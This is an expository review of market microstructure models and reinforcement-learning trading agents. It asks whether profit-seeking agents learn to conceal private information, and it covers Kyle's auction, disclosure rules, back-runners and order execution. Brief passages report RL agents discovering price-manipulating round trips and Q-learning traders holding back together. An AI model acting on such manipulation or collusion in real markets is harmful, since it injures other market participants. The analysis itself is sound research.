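# How Learned Trading Agents Come to Hide Private Information

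## Private information in markets and how trading agents learn

In finance, private information is knowledge about an asset's value that other traders lack. A trader who has it, called an informed trader, profits by buying while the price is below the true value or selling while it is above. Trading shortens this opportunity because other participants see the orders, guess that some of them come from informed traders, and move the price closer to the true value. Informed traders therefore have a reason to trade in ways that reveal less of what they know.

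Some trading software now learns its own strategy by trial and error, with profit as the only measure of success. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) note in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has approved a Nasdaq order type of this kind. Does such an agent learn to hide what it knows, even though nobody instructs it to? Concealment here means trading or communicating so that others learn less of what the agent knows, whether or not the agent intends it.

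### Kyle's single auction

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) introduced the model that most later work on this question starts from. In its simplest version, an informed trader, noise traders and a market maker trade one asset once. The asset's value v is normally distributed with mean p₀ and standard deviation σᵥ. Everyone knows this distribution, but only the informed trader knows v. Noise traders trade for reasons unrelated to the value, such as needing cash, and their combined order u has mean zero and standard deviation σᵤ. The market maker sets the price and takes the other side of every order.

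The auction runs like this:

1. The informed trader sees v and chooses an order x, positive to buy and negative to sell. At the same moment the noise traders submit u, which the informed trader can't see.
2. The market maker sees only the sum y = x + u, the order flow. It sets a single price p equal to its best estimate of v given y, and fills all the orders at that price.
3. The asset pays out v, and the informed trader earns (v − p)x.

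Competition makes the market maker price at its best estimate. Kyle points out that if two or more market makers bid for the same order flow, they drive each other's profits down to zero on average.

The problem is circular because each side's best choice depends on the other's. Lecture notes from Duke University (2025) lead up to the model with three questions: if someone who knows more than I do is selling, what should I infer, how should I respond, and what should the seller do knowing that I will respond? Kyle solves this by looking for a pair of rules that are each correct given the other.

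Take the trader's side first. Suppose the market maker moves the price by λ for each unit of order flow, so that p = p₀ + λy. Noise orders average zero, so an order of size x earns, on average,

(v − p₀)x − λx².

The first term is the trader's edge times the size of the order. The second is what the order costs by pushing the price against the trader. The best order is x = (v − p₀)/(2λ), a fixed multiple β = 1/(2λ) of the gap between the true value and the expected price. On the other side, a market maker who expects orders of the form β(v − p₀) gets the best estimate of v by setting λ = βσᵥ²/(β²σᵥ² + σᵤ²). Only one pair with a positive λ satisfies both conditions:

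- order: x = β(v − p₀), with β = σᵤ/σᵥ
- price: p = p₀ + λy, with λ = σᵥ/(2σᵤ)
- informed trader's expected profit: σᵤσᵥ/2

Here λ is the price impact and β is the trading intensity. *The Privacy Subsidy* (Nakamura, 2026) rederives the equilibrium and shows that the noise traders lose exactly what the informed trader gains, while the market maker breaks even.

With both standard deviations equal to 1, β is 1 and λ is ½. Suppose the asset is worth one dollar more than everyone else expects. The informed trader buys one unit, which raises the price by 50 cents on average, and earns the other 50 cents. Buying two units would raise the expected price to the true value and earn nothing on average, while buying half a unit would earn 37.5 cents. The profit in any single auction depends heavily on the noise traders' orders. If they sell one unit, the net order flow is zero, the price doesn't change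 and the informed trader earns the whole dollar. If they buy one unit, it earns nothing.

Price informativeness is how much of the private information an observer can infer from the price or the order flow. In Kyle's auction, seeing the price cuts the variance of v by exactly half. Dou and colleagues measure informativeness as the variance of informed orders divided by the variance of noise orders, and this ratio is 1 in Kyle's equilibrium with one informed trader.

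The half doesn't depend on how much noise there is, and the algebra that shows this is short.

If σᵤ doubles to 2, the informed trader doubles its order, the price impact falls to ¼ and the expected profit doubles to 1, but the price still reveals half of the trader's private information. Kyle describes noise trading as camouflage. The informed trader uses the extra camouflage to make bigger trades, so the extra noise raises its profit without hiding more of its information.

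Secrecy also has a best amount. Keep both standard deviations at 1, and suppose the trader sticks to one intensity for long enough that the market maker learns it and sets λ to match. The formulas above then give:

| Trading intensity β | Price impact λ | Share of variance revealed | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 20% | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 80% | 0.4 |

A trader seeking profit would choose the middle row, while one who valued secrecy for its own sake would choose the top row or an even lower value.

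### How an agent learns to trade

Unlike Kyle's trader, a reinforcement learning (RL) agent has no equations to solve, and it may not represent the market maker at all. It works with a state (what it can observe before acting), an action (here the size of its order) and a reward (the trading profit that follows). In the experiments of Dou and colleagues, the state consists of the previous price and the asset's previous and current values.

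Their agents use Q-learning, one of the simplest RL methods. The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, x) for every pair of state and action, which is its running estimate of the profit, now and later, from placing order x in state s. After each trade it changes one entry:

new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, x) + α · [profit + ρ · highest Q in the next state]

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the latest experience gets. Dou and colleagues call it the forgetting rate because a high α quickly erases the effect of earlier experience. The discount factor ρ sets how much future profit counts.

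In the earlier example, the asset is worth a dollar more than expected. If the entry for "buy one unit" starts at 0.40, with α at 0.1 and ρ at 0, and the noise traders sell one unit, the agent earns a dollar and the entry rises to 0.46. If they buy one unit the next time, the agent earns nothing and the entry drops to 0.414. The true average is 0.50, and the estimate fluctuates around it. A smaller α reduces the fluctuation, but learning then takes many more rounds.

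The agent also has to explore. It usually picks the order with the highest entry, but sometimes it picks one at random, with a probability that shrinks towards zero as training goes on. Otherwise, it might never retry an order that looked bad early on.

Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy, usually a neural network, instead of a table, so that actions with better-than-usual results become more likely. In self-play, every trader in the market is a copy of the policy being trained. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) uses self-play to train language models as traders.

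When several agents learn at once, each one's market shifts as the others change, and nothing guarantees that they reach an equilibrium like Kyle's. Cheridito, Dupret and Wu (2025) point out in *ABIDES-MARL* that if training settles down, one more update finds no improvement, but there may still be a profitable change of strategy that the algorithm never came across.

Learners can reach Kyle's solution, though. Friedrich and Teichmann (2020), in *Deep Investing in Kyle's Single Period Model*, gave the informed trader and the market maker a small neural network each and trained the two in turn, the trader on its profit and the market maker on the squared error of its price. Both networks converged almost perfectly to Kyle's straight lines, in eight rounds of training when the trader's orders started as pure noise. So an agent with profit as its only goal can learn to trade at the intensity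 that leaves half of its information private. However, the trader's training runs through the market maker's pricing network, which shows how a slightly different order would have changed the price. A Q-learner has to place that order to find out.

### Revealing less, adding noise, sending false signals

An agent can make its private information harder to infer in several ways. It can reveal less by placing smaller orders or saying less. It can add noise by varying its orders at random, so that each one is weaker evidence of what it knows. Or it can send a false signal, which is an order or message meant to mislead others. For example, it might sell a little so that it can buy at a lower price afterwards.

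Only the first of these is profitable in a single auction. With the earlier numbers (λ = ½), adding random variation with a variance of 1 to the trader's usual order costs λ × 1 = 0.5 on average, which is its entire expected profit. Kyle notes that randomising is never optimal in this auction. A false signal does worse. If the asset is worth a dollar more than expected and the trader sells half a unit, it loses 62.5 cents on average and has no later round in which to win the money back. Noise and false signals can earn money only if there are several rounds of trading or an audience outside the auction.

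*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) gives an example close to the false signal. In simulated markets, an RL agent with no knowledge of how trades moved the price found round trips (buying and then selling again, or the reverse) that profited from its own effect on the price. Whether this misled anyone depends on why the price moved.

### Saving cost or hiding information

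The same doubt applies to small orders. Large orders cost more per unit because they move the price further, so an agent that learns to place small ones may only be avoiding that cost rather than hiding its information.

In an experiment by Cheridito and colleagues, an agent had to buy 1,000 units over 20 periods in a market where a formula moved the price by a fixed amount for every unit bought. The agent knew nothing about the asset's value, so it had no private information to hide, and there was no market maker to draw conclusions from its orders. It still learned to spread its purchases over time, very close to the mathematically optimal schedule, because doing so reduced its costs.

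The trader in Kyle's model is not clearly hiding its information, although the word "camouflage" suggests that it is. It takes the pricing rule as given when it chooses its order, so it would place the same order if a machine charged it the same λ of ½ for reasons unrelated to information. Order size alone therefore can't show whether the trader is hiding information or only limiting its trading costs. That depends on where the price impact comes from.

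The case that an agent is concealing information is stronger if whoever sets the price infers the asset's value from the orders, and if the agent's behaviour changes when that inference is switched off. Nakamura's model shows what change to expect. The market maker in the model sees the order flow with added random noise, as on some cryptocurrency exchanges built for privacy. When that noise also has a standard deviation of 1, λ falls from 0.5 to about 0.35, the informed trader's intensity rises from 1 to about 1.41, and its expected profit rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. As the noise increases further, λ falls towards zero and the trader's restraint disappears. If the trader were restrained by a fixed charge for large orders instead, adding noise to what the market maker sees would not change its behaviour.

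In such a test, a learned agent has to learn from scratch in each version of the market, because a finished policy would keep trading as it did in training. A positive result shows that the agent's restraint depends on someone reading its orders, but not that the agent represents that reader in any way. A Q-table of prices and values has no obvious place for such a representation.

Some published experiments already provide a way, more or less, to vary whether prices reflect inference from trading. In the market of Dou and colleagues, the price is a blend of two extremes. At one, it equals the market maker's estimate of the value, as in Kyle's model. At the other, it only balances supply and demand, through investors who buy when the price is low and infer nothing from it. Moving between the extremes changes both the inference and the price impact, so a fair comparison has to account for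 both. Tran and Yu hold the price impact, λ, fixed in their main runs with language models and re-estimate it from the agents' trading in their runs with Q-learners. An agent that trades less under a fixed λ is reducing its trading costs, since the pricing rule stays the same whatever it does.

A market maker can also learn without inferring an asset's true value. In the multi-agent experiments of Cheridito and colleagues, market makers earn rewards for quoting above the common price on the orders they fill. These rewards always sum to zero across market makers and do not include the asset's true value.

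In real markets nobody writes the pricing rule, and researchers disagree about what moves prices. Bouchaud (2009), in *Price Impact*, describes three possibilities: traders forecast price changes that would have happened anyway, their orders reveal information, or an extra buy order raises the price mechanically, whatever anyone believes. Farmer and Zamani, in *Mechanical vs. informational components of price impact*, tried to separate the last two by defining mechanical impact as the price change that would remain if nobody changed any later decision. They found that an order's impact is entirely mechanical at first. The mechanical part then fades to zero, while the informational part grows to a lasting level about twice the initial impact.

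More recently, Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025), in *The "double" square-root law*, used Tokyo Stock Exchange records from 2012 to 2018 that identify the trader behind each order. They shuffled the identities to assemble artificial large orders out of unrelated trades, and these moved the price just as real large orders did. They conclude that impact is "essentially mechanical". The shuffling result seems weaker evidence against Kyle than that conclusion implies, because the market maker in his model can't tell traders apart and would respond to shuffled orders in the same way. They also find that impact grows with the square root of an order's size, which is harder to reconcile with Kyle's model, where impact grows in proportion to size.

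Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, add that picking out one participant's trades from an anonymous stream would take implausibly good signal processing, though they say the explanation of the square-root law is still open to debate. If the mechanical account is right, an algorithm that splits a large order on a real exchange may be keeping its costs down, as the agent with 1,000 units to buy did, in a market where other participants aren't identifying its trades.

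## Why an informed trader gains by spreading and randomising orders

In a single auction, the informed trader has no reason to save information, because there is no later round in which to use it. Kyle's full model has a series of auctions before everyone learns the asset's value. The market maker remembers all the earlier order flow, so buying now raises the price the trader will face in the next round. To maximise its total profit, the trader has to decide how much of its advantage to use in each round.

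### Two auctions

The smallest case has two auctions, a value variance of 1, and a noise variance of 1 in each auction. Kyle solves such problems backwards, starting from the last auction.

The second auction is the last, so the trader no longer has to consider how an order affects later profits. The single-auction formulas therefore apply again, with Σ, the variance left after the first auction, replacing the original variance. The price impact is λ₂ = √Σ/2, and a trader facing a gap of v − p₁ earns (v − p₁)²/(4λ₂) on average.

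In the first auction, then, an order of size x earns in total

(v − p₀)x − λ₁x² + [(v − p₀ − λ₁x)² + λ₁²]/(4λ₂).

The first two terms are the profit from the single auction. The bracket is the average squared gap left over for the second one, and it shrinks as the trader buys more. (The λ₁² inside it comes from the noise traders, who knock the first price about at random and so create mispricing for the informed trader to exploit later.)

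The market maker's inference works as before, with λ₁ = β₁/(β₁² + 1) and Σ = 1/(β₁² + 1). Together the conditions reduce to r³ − 2r² − r + 1 = 0, where r² is the share of the variance that the first auction reveals. The only root between 0 and 1 is r ≈ 0.555, which gives:

| | Single auction | First of two | Second of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading intensity β | 1 | 0.667 | 1.202 |
| Price impact λ | 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.416 |
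| Share of original variance revealed | 50% | 30.8% | 34.6% |
| Expected profit | 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.416 |

Total profit over the two auctions is 0.878. If the asset is worth a dollar more than expected, the trader buys two thirds of a unit in the first auction, whereas a trader with only one auction would buy a whole unit. Compared with buying the whole unit at the same price impact, the trader earns about 8 cents less in the first auction and about 11 cents more in the second.

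The incentive to hold back in the first auction is small once the market maker has adjusted to it. A trader that ignored the future and played the single-auction strategy twice would earn 0.854, and holding back adds less than 3% to that. The incentive is stronger while the market maker still expects the single-auction strategy, because it then believes that the first auction has revealed half of the information and sets a low price impact of 0.354 in the second. Against those prices, the best first-auction intensity is only about 0.45, and it earns 0.95. If the market maker adapts slowly, then early in training a learning agent could therefore gain more from holding back than it would in equilibrium.

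### Many auctions

The two-auction example also gave the trader more noise to hide in, since each auction brought its own. To isolate the effect of splitting, hold the day's total noise variance at 1 and divide it equally among the auctions. Kyle's recursion then gives:

| Number of auctions | Revealed in the first | Revealed by the end | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 31% | 65% | 0.62 |
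| 4 | 18% | 78% | 0.73 |
| Continuous trading | almost none | 100% | 1.00 |

In Kyle's model, the informed trader earns more when there are more auctions, even though prices reveal more of the trader's private information by the close. The trader hides information only to delay its release. It profits from the timing, and has no use for information that is still secret when trading ends.

In the continuous limit, the price impact is constant at λ = σᵥ/σᵤ, where σᵤ² is now the noise variance of the whole day. The remaining variance falls in a straight line from σᵥ² to zero, so prices reveal information at a constant rate. Expected profit is σᵥσᵤ, twice that of a single auction. The trader's intensity rises towards the close because the gap between the asset's value and its price shrinks.

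Kyle's argument for the constant price impact also rules out a kind of manipulation. Suppose the impact were going to fall from 1 to 0.5 at noon. Before noon the trader could buy 10 units in tiny pieces, pushing the price up by 10 and paying an average of 5 above the starting price. Selling them after noon would lower the price by only 5, so the average sale would be at 7.5 above the starting price, and the trader would make 25 without knowing anything about the asset. Larger round trips would make more, without limit, which cannot happen in equilibrium. If the impact were going to rise instead, the trader would use all its information before the rise, which contradicts the idea that there is anything left to learn afterwards.

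Once the impact is constant, any smooth schedule that brings the price to the true value by the close earns the trader the same expected profit. The even pace comes from the market maker's side of the problem, because a constant λ is the correct inference from order flow only at that pace. So a learning agent in a market with very frequent auctions might earn almost the same reward from any gradual schedule, and its final choice could depend a lot on chance.

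Half of the continuous-time profit comes from the initial gap between price and value. The other half comes from the noise traders, whose orders keep pushing the price away from the value while the informed trader pushes it back. Kyle points out that the informed trader's volume is small compared with the noise traders' volume, but the informed trader determines where the price ends up because its orders are correlated over time and the noise traders' orders are not.

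All of this describes an equilibrium in which orders and prices follow linear rules. Kyle proves that only one such equilibrium exists and suspects, but does not prove, that there are no nonlinear ones.

### When every trade becomes public

Splitting orders protects the trader only while nobody can tell its orders from the noise. In *Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades*, Huddart, Hughes and Levine (2001) studied what happens when regulation forces insiders to disclose each trade after making it.

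A predictable rule fails when the trader's orders are disclosed. If the first order is always β₁(v − p₀), anyone who reads the disclosure can divide by β₁, add p₀ and recover v. The market maker would then treat the second auction's order flow as pure noise and stop moving the price in response to it. But then the trader could place a misleading first order and afterwards trade as much as it liked at a fixed, wrong price. The trader therefore adds a random amount to its order, so that the disclosure gives only a rough idea of the value.

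Yan, Yang and colleagues, in *Kyle Meets Friedman*, study a more general model that contains this one as a special case, with formulas for every quantity. With two auctions and all variances equal to 1, the first order is

x₁ = 0.707(v − p₀) + z,

where z is deliberate noise with a variance of 0.5. The information part also has a variance of 0.5, so exactly half of the variance of the first trade is noise. The trader adds none to the second order, since nothing comes after it. It earns 0.354 in each auction and 0.707 in total, against 0.878 without disclosure.

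The noise often sends the trader the wrong way. In a quarter of cases it starts by selling an asset it knows to be underpriced, or buying one it knows to be overpriced. The table shows why it can afford to, for an asset worth a dollar more than expected:

| First order | Profit in first auction | Profit in second auction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell 1 unit | −1.35 | 2.06 | 0.71 |
| No trade | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
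| Buy 0.71 units | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| Buy 2 units | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.71 |

The trader's total profit is the same on average whatever the first order is. A sale loses money immediately, but its disclosure then lowers the price, which leaves a wider gap between the price and the asset's value for later trades to exploit.

*Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades* calls adding randomness to orders dissimulation and treats it as distinct from manipulation. The model partly supports this distinction. The random part of the order is as likely to exaggerate the trader's information as to contradict it, and the market maker, who knows how much noise to expect, sets prices that are right on average. But when the trader sells an asset they know is underpriced, the market is left with a worse estimate of its value, and the trader profits from that error.

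Disclosure makes the market learn faster, even though the trader tries to slow that learning. Order flow in the first auction reveals 25% of the variance, compared with 31% in the version without disclosure. Disclosing the trade then raises this to 50%, and after the second auction and its disclosure, it reaches 100%.

In Yan and colleagues' formulas for ten auctions, nine tenths of the variance in the insider's first trade is added noise. This share falls with each trade and reaches zero in the last. If the day's total noise trading stays fixed, the insider's total profit is 0.5 however many auctions there are. Disclosure therefore removes the whole gain from splitting orders, which would otherwise double the profit in the continuous limit.

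Random orders are better evidence of concealment than small ones, because a trader that only wanted to limit its price impact would never randomise. The noise in the first order costs λ × 0.5, or about 0.18, which is a third of what the trader would otherwise make in that auction at the same prices. If nobody read the disclosures, the trader would get no benefit from this cost. For a learned agent, the obvious alternative explanation is leftover exploration, so the useful comparison is between an agent whose trades others can see afterwards and one trained in the same way whose trades stay hidden.

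It is less clear that a learning agent would find this tactic. Every first order earns the same in equilibrium, so the agent gains nothing on any single trade by adding noise. If it stops adding noise, its total profit falls towards 0.5, but only after others have learned to read its orders. Yan and colleagues find that an insider who could commit in advance to some amount of noise would choose the equilibrium amount, so an agent could learn the tactic by comparing whole strategies over long stretches, with a market maker adapting to each. Whether an agent can randomise also depends on its algorithm. Once a Q-learner has stopped exploring, it places the same order whenever it meets the same state, so it can't randomise unless the state contains something random that others don't see. A policy-gradient agent can continue to choose randomly among several orders.

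Insiders don't always have a reason to randomise, even under full disclosure. In *Kyle Meets Friedman*, Yan and colleagues show that an insider who receives new information over time manages it as a household manages income. Suppose 70% of the information arrives before the first auction and 30% before the second. The insider uses 50% in each, adding noise to the first trade to save the other 20% for the second. If the percentages are reversed, it would like to use more than 30% in the first auction but can't, so it uses all it has and adds no noise. It also saves more when it is unsure how much information is still to come.

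### Traders who study past orders

Most trading firms don't publish their orders, but others may still detect them. Yang and Zhu (2020), in *Back-Running*, extend the two-auction model with traders who know nothing about the asset itself. After the first auction, these back-runners get a signal of how much the informed trader bought or sold. The market maker doesn't see this signal. The back-runners then trade in the second auction on what they infer from it.

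With one informed trader, equal noise in both auctions and a perfect signal, their formulas give the following figures. The top row is Kyle's original case.

| Back-runners | Variance of deliberate noise in first order | Informed trader's profit | Back-runners' combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.878 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.647 | 0.185 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.681 | 0.056 |
| Very many | 0.50 | 0.707 | close to 0 |

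Very many back-runners have the same effect as public disclosure, because they compete until the price reflects everything they have inferred. A single back-runner hurts the informed trader most. It has no rivals and can keep a good part of the profit, while the informed trader hardly randomises at all. When there are more back-runners, the informed trader adds more noise to its first order, and they trade on that noise. The informed trader profits from their mistakes because it alone knows how much of the order was noise. Yang and Zhu find that, for the same reason, more accurate signals can lower the back-runners' profits and raise the informed trader's when there are enough back-runners.

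The informed trader randomises orders only when the back-runners' signals are precise enough. With one back-runner, the standard deviation of the signal's error must be below about 0.18 times that of the noise trading. With ten back-runners, the threshold rises to about 1.2 times. Yang and Zhu take this as a sign that randomising should be common in practice, since ten is roughly the number of high-frequency firms in one Swedish dataset and, with that many, the signals needn't be very precise.

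Their account also suggests that splitting an order too regularly can backfire, because equal pieces at equal intervals leave a pattern for others to find. Yang and Zhu cite a 2018 study by Sağlam, who found that client orders cost more to execute when brokers split them in a regular way, and they interpret the extra cost as a result of being detected. In a real market, traders may randomise the timing or speed of their trades as well as the size.

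### How much to reveal in a repeated game

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied the same problem in game theory in the 1960s, well before Kyle. In their setup, two players with opposed interests play the same game repeatedly. Only one knows which of two possible games it is, but both see every move. If the informed player always makes the move that suits the true game, the opponent soon works out which game it is, but if the informed player ignores its knowledge when choosing moves, it gains nothing from having it.

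In some games the best strategy lies between these extremes. The table gives the informed player's payoff in game A, then in game B. The opponent loses whatever the informed player wins. The opponent initially considers both games equally likely and doesn't see the payoffs during play.

| | Opponent plays Left | Opponent plays Middle | Opponent plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed player plays Up | 4 or 0 | 0 or 4 | 2 or −2 |
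| Informed player plays Down | 4 or 0 | 0 or 4 | −2 or 2 |

An opponent who knows the game is A plays Middle every time and loses nothing, and one who knows it is B does the same by playing Left. An opponent who has learned nothing about which game it is plays Right and also loses nothing on average. Full disclosure and full secrecy are therefore both worth zero to the informed player.

Now suppose the informed player picks one move at random and plays it in every round. It picks Up with probability 3/4 in game A and 1/4 in game B. An opponent who sees Up puts the chance of game A at 75%. On average, the opponent would then lose 3 per round by playing Left, and 1 by playing Middle or Right. After Down, the situation is the mirror image. The informed player therefore secures 1 per round by revealing part of what it knows.

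Aumann and Maschler's theorem covers every game of this kind. It uses a plot of what the informed player would earn if it ignored its own information, for each belief the opponent might hold. Over many rounds, the most the player can guarantee itself per round is given by the lowest curve that lies on or above this plot and has no dips (the smallest concave function above it). The player gains from revealing information only where the plot dips, as it does here at 50%, and it does so by revealing just enough to move the opponent's belief to one edge of the dip or the other.

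*The Durable Information Monopolist* (Anderson and Smith, 2008), a preliminary draft, converts a version of Kyle's model with limited order sizes into a repeated game. A trader that ignores its information earns zero whatever the market believes, so the plot of its payoff against the market's belief is flat, with no dip. If others could see the trader's actions perfectly and the trader didn't discount the future, it could do no better than to reveal nothing, and its information would be worthless.

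The theorem is about the average profit per round, so it is consistent with the insider who discloses every trade and still makes money. With a noise variance of 1 in every auction, that insider's total profit is half the square root of the number of auctions. Over 100 auctions the insider earns 5, or 0.05 per auction, and this average falls towards zero as the number of auctions grows.

Noise trading makes it worthwhile to use information gradually, and Anderson and Smith work out how the pace depends on the trader's patience. If the interest rate quadruples, the trader uses its information twice as fast and the information is worth half as much. Lowering an RL agent's discount factor ρ should similarly make it trade more openly. An experimenter who sets ρ low may therefore find little concealment simply because the agent is impatient.

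### Several traders with the same information

So far, only one trader has had the private information. Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992) modelled several traders with the same information and found that they no longer release it slowly. Each trader knows that the others' buying will raise the price, so waiting means paying more.

In the two-auction example, two informed traders who both know v each start with an intensity of 0.57, a little lower than the lone trader's 0.67, but their combined intensity is 1.14. The first auction now reveals 56% of the variance, compared with 31% for one trader, and by the end 85% has been revealed. Together they earn 0.807, less than the 0.878 they could share if they agreed to act as one trader. With more auctions, they compete even harder to trade early, and nearly all the information comes out in the first few.

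Informed traders race to use the information they have in common. Yang and Zhu summarise a later result by Back, Cao and Willard (2000), who gave each trader a somewhat different signal and found that the part the signals share comes out very quickly and the rest very slowly. In Yang and Zhu's own model, each informed trader holds a separate piece of information, so nobody has to hurry. Two software agents that buy the same data feed would therefore race each other, while agents with different data would each behave more like Kyle's lone trader. This reasoning also assumes that rivals can't keep holding back together, but in Dou and colleagues' experiments Q-learning traders sometimes do.

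### Splitting without inside information

Like the agent with 1,000 units to buy, a trader with no information about the asset saves money by splitting its order. Suppose it must buy one unit, and each unit bought raises the price by 50 cents. A single order costs 50 cents more than the starting price. Two half-unit orders cost 37.5 cents more in total, because the first goes through before the second pushes the price up. With many very small orders, the extra cost falls to about 25 cents. The informed trader in Kyle's model gets the same saving.

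*Information and Trading Targets in a Dynamic Market Equilibrium* (Choi, Larsen and Seppi, 2015) models a market with both Kyle's informed trader and a rebalancer, such as an index fund, that has to reach a certain holding by the end of the day and wants to do so cheaply. Both spread their orders over many rounds, which makes it harder to tell the two traders apart, and the rebalancer's orders help hide the informed trader's. The rebalancer can subtract its own orders from the total, so it reads the rest of the order flow better than the market makers do. It may start the day knowing nothing about the asset's value and end it partly informed.

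Traders who split their orders can have private information only about their own trading plans. *Learning about latent dynamic trading demand* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2021) models a market in which nobody has private information about the asset's value, but large investors keep private how much they still intend to trade. Other traders estimate this amount from the small orders they observe and trade ahead of the remaining orders.

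Unlike an informed trader in these models, an uninformed one can sometimes gain by being recognised. If market makers can predict the uninformed trader's orders and know that the orders carry no information, they have no reason to move the price. Economists call trading openly in this way sunshine trading. Choi and colleagues find that it saves the rebalancer in their model only a little, so a trader who doesn't trade openly isn't necessarily informed.

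It is easier to tell an informed trader from a rebalancer by how each responds to the price. In the model, the informed trader's order is proportional to v − p, the remaining gap between the asset's value v and its price p. The rebalancer's order depends on how much it still has to buy and on what the market expects of it. In a simulation, the experimenter knows v and can push the price above it with an extra noise order. The informed trader then switches to selling, while a rebalancer with most of its target still to buy will usually keep buying.

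## What single learning agents do with order size and timing

Most experiments with a single learning trader give it the rebalancer's job of buying or selling a fixed number of shares by a deadline. Its only secret is how much it still has to trade. Hiding that is useful only if someone in the market is looking for it, and most of these experiments don't include anyone who is.

### Learning to execute an order

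*Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Trade Execution* (Nevmyvaka, Feng and Kearns, 2006) reports the first large experiment of this kind, which used a year and a half of order records from the Nasdaq exchange. These records show the order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell. A trader can add an offer to the list and wait (a limit order), or trade at once against the best offers already there (a market order).

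At regular intervals, the agent chose a new price at which to offer all its remaining shares. At the deadline, it traded whatever was left with a market order. Its goal was a low implementation shortfall, which is the gap between the price when the order arrived and the average price the agent obtained. Its shortfall was around half that of simple strategies, such as posting one offer and leaving it until the deadline.

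Hendricks and Wilcox (2014), in *A reinforcement learning extension to the Almgren-Chriss framework for optimal trade execution*, chose a more demanding benchmark. The Almgren-Chriss schedule balances two risks of selling a large block of shares. Selling quickly pushes the price down, while selling slowly leaves the remaining shares exposed to random price changes. If price impact grows in proportion to the speed of trading, the best number of shares to still hold at time t is

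X · sinh(κ(T − t)) / sinh(κT),

where X is the size of the order and T is the deadline. The urgency κ rises with the price's volatility and the trader's dislike of risk, and falls as trading quickly becomes more expensive. When κ is close to zero, the trader sells equal slices. With κT = 2, a trader with 1,000 shares and four periods sells 413, 263, 180 and then 144. The formula takes no account of whether anyone can recognise the pattern.

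The agent in this study used Q-learning to adjust the schedule. Every five minutes it bought between 0 and 2 times the scheduled amount, in steps of 0.25. Its inputs were the time left, the shares left, the spread (the gap between the best buying and selling prices) and the volume on offer. Hendricks and Wilcox trained it on Johannesburg order records from the first half of 2012 and tested it on the second half.

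The agent's median cost was 4.8% lower than the schedule's on average, and 10.3% lower in the best set-up, where it had 20 minutes to buy 100,000 shares. But for hour-long orders starting at ten in the morning, it did 22% to 25% worse than the schedule. Its costs also varied more from day to day.

Both studies trained their agents on recordings, so the agents could not have learned to conceal their trading. If an agent buys 10,000 shares, it pays more because it uses up the cheapest offers, but the next five minutes of the recording are the same as if it had bought nothing, so nobody can notice the buying and raise the price. When the agent varies its order sizes, it is waiting for moments when buying is cheap.

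### An agent in a simulated order book

Dicks and Gebbie (2022), in *A simple learning agent interacting with an agent-based market model*, put a similar agent into a simulated market that reacts to its orders. In this market, 30 programs posted limit orders and 14 placed market orders. Eight of the 14 followed recent price trends, and six traded towards their own fixed estimates of the asset's value. The researchers tuned the simulation to resemble one day's trading in a single Johannesburg stock.

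The agent had to sell 21,500, 43,000 or 86,000 shares, the largest of which was about 12% of a day's trading. The designers divided each total into 430 equal slices, and at each decision the agent could again sell between 0 and 2 times the slice, so it needed at least 215 orders to sell everything. Dicks and Gebbie describe it as an "order-splitting agent by construction", so the experiment could show only how the agent would split the total, not whether it would choose to.

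The reward was the money from each sale. Over 1,000 simulated days of training, the agents moved towards fewer, larger orders. Dicks and Gebbie suggest this was a response to thin trading, since shares left unsold at the end earned nothing.

The other patterns the agents learned depended on how finely they could distinguish market conditions. Agents that divided each of their four observations into five levels, giving 625 possible situations, sold more at the start and less towards the end. Agents with ten levels had 10,000 possible situations, were still encountering new ones when training stopped, and did not learn this pattern. Only one of the three five-level agents learned to sell more when the spread was narrow and demand was high, while the ten-level agents did the opposite. No agent reliably got more than the starting price for its shares.

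Selling early makes sense for an agent that might not finish selling in time. Kyle's informed trader does not face this deadline pressure, because it can leave some of its information unused if the price moves against it.

The agent also changed the pattern of buy and sell orders. On real exchanges, buy orders tend to follow buy orders and sell orders tend to follow sell orders, mainly because traders split large orders. This persistence could also reveal a split order. In the simulation without the agent, runs of same-side orders lasted longer than on the real exchange because the trend followers all traded in the same direction. Adding a learning seller could shorten these runs, and with three of the six agents, the persistence faded in a more realistic way. The seller's orders probably interrupted the trend followers' runs of buying.

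Price changes also became more likely to reverse. The Hurst exponent, which is 0.5 for a random walk and lower when price changes tend to reverse, was already about 0.40 in the simulated market without the agent. It fell further with the agent present, most clearly when the agent had a large order to sell. The relationship between the size of a trade and its effect on the price kept its shape.

The other traders in this market respond to the agent by fixed rules. The programs posting limit orders react to the balance of buy and sell offers, and the rest react to the price. None of them tries to detect a large seller, so the price impact is mechanical even though it comes partly from their reactions. To test whether the agent's orders were hard to detect, an experimenter would need to add a trader that profits from predicting them.

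### Agents that trade on a signal

An agent with a private signal has something more valuable to hide. *Deep reinforcement learning for optimal trading with partial information* (2025) studies one such agent.

The signal in this study tends to return to an average, in a way that depends on a hidden regime that changes over time. The agents learned by deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains a neural network to output one action for each situation. An agent that could see the regime learned a separate policy for each one, switching sharply between betting on a rise and betting on a fall, while an agent that could not see it traded the same way in every regime. Anyone who saw the first agent's positions alongside the signal could therefore often have worked out the regime.

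*Spreads Don't Price a Rival Market Maker's Information* (2026) gives the private signal to a market maker. Its baseline test has only one strategic market maker, whose best strategy can be calculated exactly. A perfect signal raises the best possible profit from 117.9 to 161.5. When the signal is positive, the best strategy is to quote a buying price close to the market price and a selling price further from it. The correlation between this tilt and the signal is 0.93 in absolute value, so the quotes nearly reveal the signal.

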